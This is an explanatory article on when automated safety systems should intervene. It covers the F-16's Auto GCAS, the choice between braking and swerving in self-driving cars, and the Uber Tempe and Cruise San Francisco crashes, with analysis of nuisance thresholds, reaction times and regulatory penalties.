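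### One cycle

The F-16's computer repeats the same calculation 12 times a second:

1. It finds the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and places it on a stored map of ground heights with a point about every 90 metres.
2. It scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead of the aircraft and keeps the highest point at each distance. This turns the landscape into a simple profile of height against distance.
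3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now. The path consists of a short delay, a roll until the wings are level, a 5 g pull and a climb.
4. It compares this path with the ground profile, adding a buffer for errors in the map, the position and the prediction.
5. If the path clears the ground, the computer does nothing. If the path touches the profile, the autopilot carries out the recovery.
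6. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back.

Auto GCAS checks whether an immediate pull-up would still avoid the ground. An aircraft can therefore point straight at a mountain without triggering the system until just before the point of no return. Waiting until then has almost no downside and gives the pilot another chance to pull up.

A fighter climbs so well that it needs only one avoidance manoeuvre. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the guide to an effort to build open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that slower, less powerful planes need at least three: a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side.

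### Why avoiding collisions comes last

Mark Skoog managed the project at NASA. Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, lists the design requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Prevent collisions.

Although the system's only purpose is to prevent collisions, the first requirement means that it should act only when it is reasonably certain not to make things worse. If its sensors gave a wrong reading of the aircraft's orientation, the autopilot could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's guide says that a system that can't verify such readings should shut itself off.

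The second requirement comes from experience with warning systems. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) report in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots quickly learned to ignore false warnings or switched the systems off. Suppose one version of Auto GCAS acted early enough to prevent every crash, but annoyed 10% of pilots into turning it off. If those pilots were as likely to crash as anyone else, it would prevent 90% of crashes. A version that acted too late to prevent 2% of crashes, but that every pilot left on, would prevent 98%.

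If the engineers had followed the ranking literally, they could not have accepted even one nuisance activation, no matter how many lives that would save. In practice, they compromised. Early versions stopped pilots from flying as low as they wanted in canyons, because the computer treated points on the canyon wall as ground ahead. The engineers made the computer scan a narrower area when a pilot was flying low on purpose, which reduced both nuisance activations and protection.

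### Measuring the nuisance threshold

The US Air Force and Sweden ran flight tests in 1997 to find out how late the system should act. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. Test pilots flew toward terrain in various conditions and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had started sooner or later than they meant to.

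The engineers compared the start of each recovery with the last instant at which a hard pull-up would still have cleared the ground. Pilots considered an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began more than about 1.5 seconds before that instant, and acceptable if it began later. Auto GCAS therefore has to start its recovery within 1.5 seconds after the latest point at which a pilot would voluntarily pull up, and its allowance for errors has to fit into the same 1.5 seconds.

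Earlier researchers had tried to define a nuisance by height above the ground, but whether a given height is safe depends on the aircraft's speed and dive angle. In 1.5 seconds, an aircraft descends about 1,350 feet in a 55-degree dive at 650 knots, but only about 130 feet in a 10-degree dive at 300 knots.

The 1.5-second limit is also a reason not to rely on warnings. Niedober and colleagues say that even a pilot who knows where the ground is needs at least 2 seconds to react and reliably begin a proper recovery. A warning early enough to be useful must therefore come before an alert pilot feels any need to pull up. They conclude that a nuisance-free warning system is impossible, so the recovery has to be automatic.

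That conclusion assumes that pilots object to an early warning as much as to an early takeover. The flight tests didn't establish this, because the pilots rated only recoveries. But experience suggests that pilots object to early warnings strongly enough to support the conclusion. US Navy pilots commonly disabled one warning system before takeoff because it gave so many false alarms.

The threshold came from test pilots who knew they were approaching a mountain. Pilots in combat might willingly go lower, and less experienced pilots might pull up sooner. A version for small civilian aircraft did much worse in testing, activating unnecessarily on more than 30% of flights. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) presents a newer design that avoided the ground in 99.88% of simulated cases with no nuisance activations, but researchers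 can't determine from a simulation what would annoy a pilot.

### Saving an unconscious pilot

On 5 May 2016, a foreign student pilot was practising air combat in an F-16 over the southwestern United States while Major Luke O'Sullivan instructed him from another. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) reports that the student pulled up to 8.4 g and passed out, and that his aircraft began falling from 17,000 feet with its engine at full power. The times below are approximate and are measured from when he lost control.

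| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 | The aircraft is diving at almost 50 degrees. O'Sullivan calls "recover" as it passes 12,320 feet at 587 knots |
| 24 | He calls again. The dive is now 55 degrees, at 10,800 feet and 613 knots |
| Just under 26 | He calls a third time. Auto GCAS takes over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots |
| 26 to 30 | The student wakes and pulls back on the stick, raising the force from the system's usual 5 g to 9.1 g |
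| Just under 30 | The aircraft is out of the dive, having come within about 2,940 feet of the ground |

In Thuloweit's Air Force article *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student said he was confused for "one second" before he saw the ground and pulled back on the stick. The system had already started the recovery. O'Sullivan couldn't tell at first whether the student or the computer had saved the aircraft.

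It is unclear whether the student would have died without Auto GCAS. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* puts him less than four seconds from death. The recorded heights suggest about eight seconds, unless the ground ahead was higher than the ground below his lowest point. With eight seconds he might have woken and pulled out on his own, but with four he probably wouldn't have. Relying on him to recover would have been unwise in either case, since he was barely awake and a hard pull had made him pass out.

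### Results so far

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) entered the F-16 fleet in September 2014, according to *Automation saves another pilot*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since then, and that the technology moved to the F-35 in 2019. The US Navy is about to start installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

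Counting a save requires judging what would otherwise have happened, which was uncertain in the 2016 case even with a video recording. Crash counts are more reliable. The FAA VAIL Project's guide says that F-16s had no controlled flights into terrain in the first eight years after the system was introduced. That claim can only apply to aircraft equipped with the system. Many older F-16s had analogue flight computers that couldn't run it, and in 2016 the Air Force was still testing digital cards to solve this problem.

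AFRL also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. That figure is a design estimate based on past accidents. There are several known reasons why the system might fail to prevent a crash:

- It cannot move the throttle, so it may be unable to start a recovery that requires less engine power.
- It goes into standby when its navigation data become too poor.
- Its developers didn't count crashes with the landing gear down as preventable, so it isn't meant to rescue a bad landing.

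### Does it encourage bolder flying?

People who feel protected sometimes take more risks, which offsets some of the protection, an effect psychologists call risk compensation. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, warn that pilots who believe Auto GCAS will always save them may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. They are particularly concerned about two arrowheads on the pilot's display that move together as a recovery approaches. These help the pilot anticipate the takeover, but a pilot could also use them to judge how much lower to go.

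Lyons and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't measure it. The indirect evidence is fairly reassuring. If the system really prevents 98% of crashes, dangerous dives would have to become 50 times as common to cancel the benefit.

The number of saves provides another rough check. From 2000 to 2013, the US military lost 17 F-16s in the kind of crash that Auto GCAS is designed to prevent, or about 1.2 a year. At that rate, it would lose about 10 in eight years and 12 in ten. If pilots had become much more reckless, we would expect many more saves than that, but AFRL counts 11. The comparison is too crude to rule out a modest change because it ignores how many F-16s had the system and how much they flew.

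The late activation probably also discourages pilots from deliberately relying on the system. To trigger it, a pilot has to dive past the point where test pilots became uncomfortable, and the 5 g pull then ends whatever the pilot was trying to do. A greater danger is that a pilot gets used to the protection and then flies with the system in standby or moves to an aircraft without it.

### What pilots can control, and why they accepted it

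Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off during a flight. O'Sullivan's squadron has a checklist item to make sure it is on before takeoff. The system also has an override, according to a manufacturer's statement on Defence Blog. Pilots who realise they are disoriented can use a separate function to start a similar recovery, but that function does not account for terrain.

An override is useful if the computer is wrong, but it also lets a disoriented pilot fight a correct recovery. Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft up if the pilot does nothing, without waiting for approval, because the pilots who most need it can't give approval.

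Fighter pilots resisted automatic ground-collision avoidance for years. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about what had led them to trust the system, and the most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests, the arrowheads it displays, and the fact that it flew the same wings-level pull-up they had learned in training. Niedober and colleagues report that in a related survey, 65% of test pilots and 80% of engineers chose an arrangement in which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did.

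These pilots knew the system far better than an ordinary squadron would, and Niedober and colleagues caution that newcomers might still resist it. Skoog told NASA that pilots' opinion of the system reversed completely within weeks of its arrival in the fleet. He had spent much of his career on the project and co-authored both trust studies, so his account isn't independent.

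## Self-driving cars: brake or swerve

Auto GCAS always pulls up, but a car that meets an obstacle can brake or steer around it. Swerving is the risky option because it can avoid the collision completely or cause a different one, since there may be a cyclist, a pavement or oncoming traffic beside the car. Braking in lane is the cautious option because it rarely puts anyone else in the car's path, but the car may not stop in time.

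### Stopping distance and swerving distance

A car travelling at speed v with a steady braking deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. Moving sideways by a distance y with a steady sideways acceleration b takes a time of √(2y/b), during which the car travels v√(2y/b) forwards. The table uses assumed values of a = 8 m/s² (firm braking), b = 5 m/s² (firm steering) and y = 2 m (the sideways movement needed to clear the obstacle).

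| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6 m | 9 m |
| 14.3 m/s (51 km/h) | 13 m | 13 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25 m | 18 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 56 m | 27 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the swerving distance but quadruples the braking distance, so above about 51 km/h swerving needs less room. The swerve has to begin at least 0.9 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, whatever the speed. Braking has to begin at least 0.6 seconds before at 36 km/h and 1.9 seconds before at 108 km/h. On a motorway, swerving can therefore still prevent a collision for about a second after it is too late to brake.

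These formulas leave out a lot, including reaction time, which adds the same distance to both options. At 108 km/h, half a second adds 15 metres. They also leave out the time tyres take to build up sideways force. If this delays the swerve by 0.2 seconds more than the brakes are delayed, the break-even speed rises to about 63 km/h.

The car also has to stop moving sideways. After the first 2 metres it is moving sideways at 4.5 m/s, and it needs another 2 metres to stop that motion. It ends up 4 metres to the side of its original path, which is more than the width of a typical lane, so it could hit someone in the next lane. Reversing the steering that sharply can also make the car skid, especially on a wet road.

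Braking and swerving also lead to different collisions when the obstacle is too close to avoid. If an obstacle appears 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 72 km/h, for example, braking cuts the speed to about 46 km/h before the impact. Swerving moves the car only 1.4 metres sideways, so one corner hits the obstacle at nearly full speed, although a glancing blow may do less damage than a head-on one.

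### How the car chooses

An automated car repeats this comparison many times a second. Its software combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of nearby objects. It labels each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else, and predicts where that object might go. A planner then generates possible paths for the car, rejects those the tyres couldn't follow and scores the rest, typically for collision risk, distance from other road users and harshness of the ride. The car starts along the best path, then repeats the process with new readings.

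*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) describes a planner that grows two branching sets of paths from the car's current position. Paths in one set are meant to get the car past the obstacle, while those in the other end in a stop or in the gentlest available collision. The car takes a path from the first set if one works and otherwise takes one from the second, so it always has a fallback ready.

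Many designers make braking in lane the default, and automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars usually works without steering. Braking mainly requires information about the stretch of road the computer is already monitoring, while swerving also requires information about road users alongside or approaching from behind and a prediction of which way the obstacle will move.

Under the threshold rule, a swerve that risks a worse collision makes sense only if that collision is unlikely enough. A car might be able to confirm this when it can see that the next lane is empty, but not when a van blocks its view.

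A false alarm also does less harm if the car only brakes. The braking jolts the passengers and startles the driver behind, who sometimes hits the car. Arab and colleagues list loss of control as another possible result of a needless evasive manoeuvre.

### What swerving could add

Arab and colleagues tested evasive minimum-risk manoeuvres, which are hard swerves and controlled skids for emergencies in which the car cannot stop in time. In their main simulation, a truck moving at 10 km/h blocks the road at a suburban T-junction. They ran 1,165 combinations of car speed (30 to 72 km/h) and warning time (0.25 to almost 3 seconds) on a dry road.

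| | Braking alone | Evasive manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 45% | 81% |
| Mean residual impact speed | 18.9 km/h | 9.0 km/h |

Most of the improvement came when the warning was between 0.7 and 1.3 seconds. With 0.7 seconds or less, no strategy succeeded more than 27% of the time. With more than 1.3 seconds, the evasive manoeuvres always worked, but braking alone usually did too.

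The 81% is a share of the combinations tested, and real emergencies aren't spread evenly across speeds and warning times. The impact speeds make most sense if each avoided collision counts as 0 km/h, because a car with half a second's warning can't slow to 9 km/h. If so, the collisions that still happened averaged about 47 km/h with evasive manoeuvres and 34 km/h with braking alone. The higher average doesn't mean that swerving made those collisions worse, since they were the cases with the least time.

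The comparison may also underestimate braking. By the study's formula, a car travelling at 72 km/h on this road can stop with about 1.0 second of warning, but in the simulation braking alone avoided no collisions above about 56 km/h. Either the simulated car braked less hard than a real one could, or the fastest runs all had very short warnings.

Slippery roads and narrow gaps remove much of the advantage. In separate runs with one second of warning, no manoeuvre avoided the truck at any speed once grip fell below 30% of its dry-road value, as it does on ice. A plain swerve failed whenever the gap was narrow, but the researchers ran only eight tests of gap width.

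The most important limitation is that the simulated car was given the positions of the truck, the road edges and the gap. The researchers varied the speed, warning time, grip and gap width, but not whether someone was standing in the gap. Their results show what swerving can achieve when the car detects everything correctly, which the car in the best-known fatal self-driving crash failed to do.

### The Tempe crash

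On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Prediction and action |
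|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her to the right |
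| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected her, roughly 350 feet (107 metres) away. With full braking it could have stopped in 2.1 seconds, so it had more than enough time.

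But whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It assumed that an "other" object was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. She was walking across the road, but the software rarely kept one label long enough to calculate any movement, and it never labeled her a pedestrian. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators sometimes saw people cross that way.

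The abandoned plan to swerve is a good argument for braking by default. The car was heading north and the woman was walking east, so steering right would have taken the car in the direction she was walking. A wrong prediction of a person's path can make a swerve cause the collision it was meant to prevent, whereas braking helps whichever way the person goes.

### The one-second delay

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It began whenever the software calculated that preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. During that second, the computer checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car manoeuvre violently.

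If the hazard was still there after a second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If braking could not prevent it, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently. The designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but probably at less than 20 mph instead of 39. If Uber had removed only the delay and kept its limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph.

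Volvo's emergency braking might have saved her, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her walk with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system began braking only 1.4 seconds before the original impact, but in the successful cases it slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, the same Volvo model either avoided a dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

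A delay like Uber's is a way of checking, like reading the second thermometer in the chemical plant. Suppose a needless emergency stop does 1 unit of harm, and waiting a second in a real emergency adds 100. Even if the wait filters out every false alarm, it is worthwhile only if fewer than about one alarm in 100 is real. Experimental software might produce that many false alarms, and the NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be technically reasonable. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. By then the car had waited and still detected the hazard, so there was little reason to brake gently.

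### The person meant to take over

Uber was relying on the operator to handle emergencies. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding.

The software did not warn the operator when the delay began, and the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert fighter pilot needs about two seconds to react, so neither the delay nor the alarm could have helped anyone who wasn't already watching the road.

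The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. Putting the operator first is defensible, since she would probably have prevented the crash if she had been watching. But the same investigators say that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as the automation becomes more reliable. Uber had installed a camera facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Five months before the crash, it had also removed the second employee from its test cars. Uber was therefore relying on a safeguard with a well-known weakness, and it exposed pedestrians to the risk without their consent.

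Uber restarted testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, Volvo's emergency braking switched on and a camera that reported inattentive operators. Its new software kept a record of an object's path when the object's label changed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that Uber also removed the delay and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase. When Uber replayed the Tempe sensor data through the new software, the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

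That replay is a weak test, because engineers had studied this crash. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after removing the delay, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph around a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. We can't infer from this how many false alarms there would have been at 45 mph in ordinary traffic.

### Braking for nothing

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, because needless hard braking injures people. In August 2026, TechCrunch published an analysis of injury reports that employers had filed with the US workplace-safety regulator. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* puts the total for 2024 and 2025 at 24 or more injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving in robotaxis operated by Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox.

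According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, a contractor that employs Waymo's testers reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after the car braked for no known reason. Zoox drivers described cars braking abruptly for debris that wasn't there, and some told TechCrunch that this was still happening in July 2026.

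Both companies pointed to the millions of miles their test cars drive, and Zoox added that hard braking is sometimes necessary. These points are fair, since Gizmodo notes that injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles, and the reports don't show how many of the stops were needless. But workplace records don't capture all the harm, because they cover employees and not paying passengers or people in other cars.

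Some of that harm falls on the car behind. In the year and a half before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 recorded crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Waymo's figures for cars without a safety driver show 44 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury, compared with 76 expected from human drivers over the same distance. That is a 42% reduction, smaller than the 96% reduction for collisions at intersections.

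Unexpected braking could explain part of the difference. A simpler explanation is that a careful car can avoid many collisions at an intersection but can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. The figures count crashes regardless of fault, so they can't separate these explanations.

### What the public will accept

Engineers can estimate the total harm from braking and from swerving, but people may not want a car to choose whichever action has the lower estimate. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked 1,638 people about this in two online experiments. The Society for Risk Analysis summarises the results in *To crash or swerve?* (2018).

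In the first experiment, a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake in its lane, with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian. Or it can brake while swerving right, which endangers a bystander on the pavement. Some participants learned that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, while others learned that the car couldn't estimate it.

More than 85% of participants preferred the car to stay in its lane when they knew the risk to the bystander, and about 70% when they didn't. When staying had a 20% chance of hitting someone and swerving had a 50% chance, nobody chose to swerve. When both chances were 50%, people still considered staying more acceptable, so they were not simply comparing the odds. An unknown risk made people more willing to swerve, which is a little surprising. Perhaps some assumed it was below 50%.

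The second experiment tested whether the result changed people's judgments, an effect called outcome bias. If the car stayed in its lane, participants gave much the same answers whether or not it hit someone. If it swerved and hit nobody, about 40% thought swerving was the right choice, but if it swerved and hit someone, fewer than 20% did.

This gives manufacturers a reason to favour braking even when a swerve would do less harm on average, because the public will probably blame them more for a swerve that goes wrong. But the preference may be weaker in other situations. In these experiments, swerving endangered a bystander on the pavement, and many people might feel differently about a swerve into an empty lane.

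### How long a person needs to decide

Some automated cars ask a person to make the choice, often with a suggestion from the computer. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured how the quality of these decisions depends on the time available and the computer's accuracy. They first asked 315 people to rate possible outcomes from −10 to 10. These were the average ratings for a driver at a junction where another vehicle might be coming.

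| Driver's decision | Another vehicle is coming | The road is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid it | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Carry on | −3.96 | 2.77 |

The best decision depends on how reliable the computer is. Suppose it reports that the road is clear and is right 90% of the time. Carrying on is then worth 90% of 2.77 minus 10% of 3.96, or about 2.1, while avoiding is worth about 0.8. If the computer is right only 60% of the time, carrying on is worth about 0.1 and avoiding about 2.4. On these ratings, carrying on after an "all clear" is the better choice only if the computer is right more than about 79% of the time.

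In the next study, 54 people used a driving simulator in which a computer made suggestions for avoiding a collision, overtaking and choosing a route. They were told the computer was 60%, 90% or 99% accurate, and had as long as they wanted to decide whether to follow its suggestions. They followed the computer more often when it was more accurate, though less often than would be expected from its accuracy. Another 54 people did the same tasks with a time limit and were told the computer was 90% accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared the value of people's decisions with the value of the best possible ones.

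| Time allowed | Average shortfall from the best decisions |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 48.8% |
| 1.5 seconds | 38.4% |
| 2.5 seconds | 24.4% |
| No limit | 15.4% |

The researchers conclude that people decide nearly rationally when they have more than 3.5 seconds. But 3.5 seconds is the average time people took when they had no limit, and nobody tested it as a limit. Decisions improved steadily with more time, with no sudden change at 3.5 seconds. The last row also comes from different people and includes all three levels of accuracy.

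When they had less time, people followed the computer's suggestion more often in the collision task and chose the more cautious action more often when overtaking. One participant explained, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear." A hurried driver is therefore bad at catching the computer's mistakes, which is what Uber had given its operator the job of doing.

Participants only had to press one of two keys while looking at a screen, and they never saw the consequences of their choice. A real driver needs more time to look up, find the hazard and move the controls. But some real decisions are simpler than the ones in the study. An attentive driver in Tempe would only have had to see a person in the road and brake, without weighing a computer's advice.

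## Self-driving cars: stop, pull over or ask a person

When a driverless robotaxi's software can't continue the trip, there is no driver to take over. The car can stop where it is, pull over, or ask a remote worker for advice. Driving on is the risky option, because it may get the car past the problem or cause a crash. Stopping, pulling over and waiting for advice are all cautious options, but they can do harm too. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi dragged a woman along the road while it was pulling over. In 2025, robotaxis waiting for advice blocked junctions there during a power cut.

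### The minimal-risk condition

When a self-driving car can't or shouldn't continue a trip, it should reach what engineers call a minimal-risk condition. The usual definition, from the engineering body SAE International's document J3016, is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Karakaya (2024) explains in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* that a car can meet this definition by stopping in its own lane or on the shoulder.

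Stopping in lane requires the least from the software, but it leaves the car where others may hit it or get stuck behind it. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car must detect what is beside and underneath it. Leaving the road, for example by driving to a depot, removes the obstruction but requires the most driving after the system has detected a reason to stop.

J3016 sorts automation into six levels and assigns responsibility for stopping, but it doesn't say whether a car should stop, pull over or ask a person. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over, and the car may be able to stop safely by itself but doesn't have to be. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the car must be able to reach a minimal-risk condition without help anywhere it is designed to operate. SAE presents all this as description, not as binding rules, but some authorities go further. According to Karakaya,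 Level 3 cars in Japan must stop themselves if necessary, and Germany's highway research institute has said since 2012 that a car should choose its lane or the hard shoulder, whichever has the lower risk.

Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk in a "minimal risk condition", as J3016 defines it, needn't be minimal, and that J3016 disclaims any role as a safety standard. A car stopped across the exit of a fire station could satisfy the definition.

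### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, one of its cars, with no passengers, set off from a traffic light beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman then began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman combined the two firms' timelines. The times below are in seconds from the robotaxi's impact with the woman.

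| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is travelling at about 5.5 mph and accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. Its speed is about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it. Its speed is 18.4 mph |
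| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software detects the wheel slip and begins to stop the car |
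| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The Nissan's driver caused the crash and fled, but the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Stopping from 18.4 mph within 21.5 feet takes a steady deceleration of about 0.5 g, which a car can easily manage on a dry road. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, even allowing for the time brakes take to respond. The software commanded braking half a second later, and the car didn't brake hard until after the impact.

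Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it wasn't designed to account for collisions between two other road users. After the Nissan struck her, the software mostly lost track of her. The robotaxi braked because it detected something in the road ahead, which it treated as a possible person.

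### Why the car moved again

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the three errors that Exponent blamed for the car's second movement. The software failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated the car's own position.

The first two errors were connected. The software used the objects it had just been tracking to work out what kind of collision had happened. But the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar at close range, and the software last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. So it registered the collision as something hitting the side of the car.

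Pulling over makes sense after a minor knock on the side, because a car standing in traffic at night can cause another crash. The robotaxi therefore set off for the roadside one-twentieth of a second after stopping, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The software stopped the car early only because of the wheel slip, without which the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software never recognised that she was there, although a side camera had her lower legs in view throughout.

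Some Cruise employees called it unrealistic to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a collision, using the phrase "insane hypothetical". The sequence was unusual, but the car didn't need to foresee it to make a better decision afterwards, because it had just hit something that might be a person and had not located that person.

The threshold rule shows how confident the car should have been that no one was trapped before it pulled over. Suppose standing in the lane for a minute does an average of 1 unit of harm, and driving off with someone underneath does 1,000. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 0.1%. Software that has lost track of what it hit can hardly be that sure. Exponent said that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

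The car could also have asked for help with little delay. Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, or roughly three seconds after it first stopped. According to an interviewer's notes, one saw the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if it blocks the road. The contractors might have needed more than a few seconds to be sure what had happened, but the car could have stayed still while they looked.

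Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the road so quickly because people had criticised them for blocking it. This is unproven but plausible, since the city had complained repeatedly in the months before the crash about stalled Cruise cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews.

### The recall and the penalties

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise said in its recall notice that the collision-detection software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay where it was. The update made cars stay still in more of these situations, and Cruise said an updated car would not have moved again on 2 October. This claim is weak evidence for the same reason as Uber's replay of the Tempe crash.

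Cruise was fined for what it told the authorities, not for the decision to pull over. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. The company planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

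California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of this omission. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case, and $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its taxi service.

Cruise admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. That is a good reason to doubt Quinn Emanuel's earlier finding of no evidence that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators. The firm was also working for Cruise and General Motors, and it didn't interview the regulators. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose, more than the crash, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service. The size of the penalties is therefore a poor guide to how bad the driving decision was.

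### What a remote adviser can do

Waymo's cars also rely on remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these agents answer specific questions from the cars, whose software can use or reject the answers. The agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

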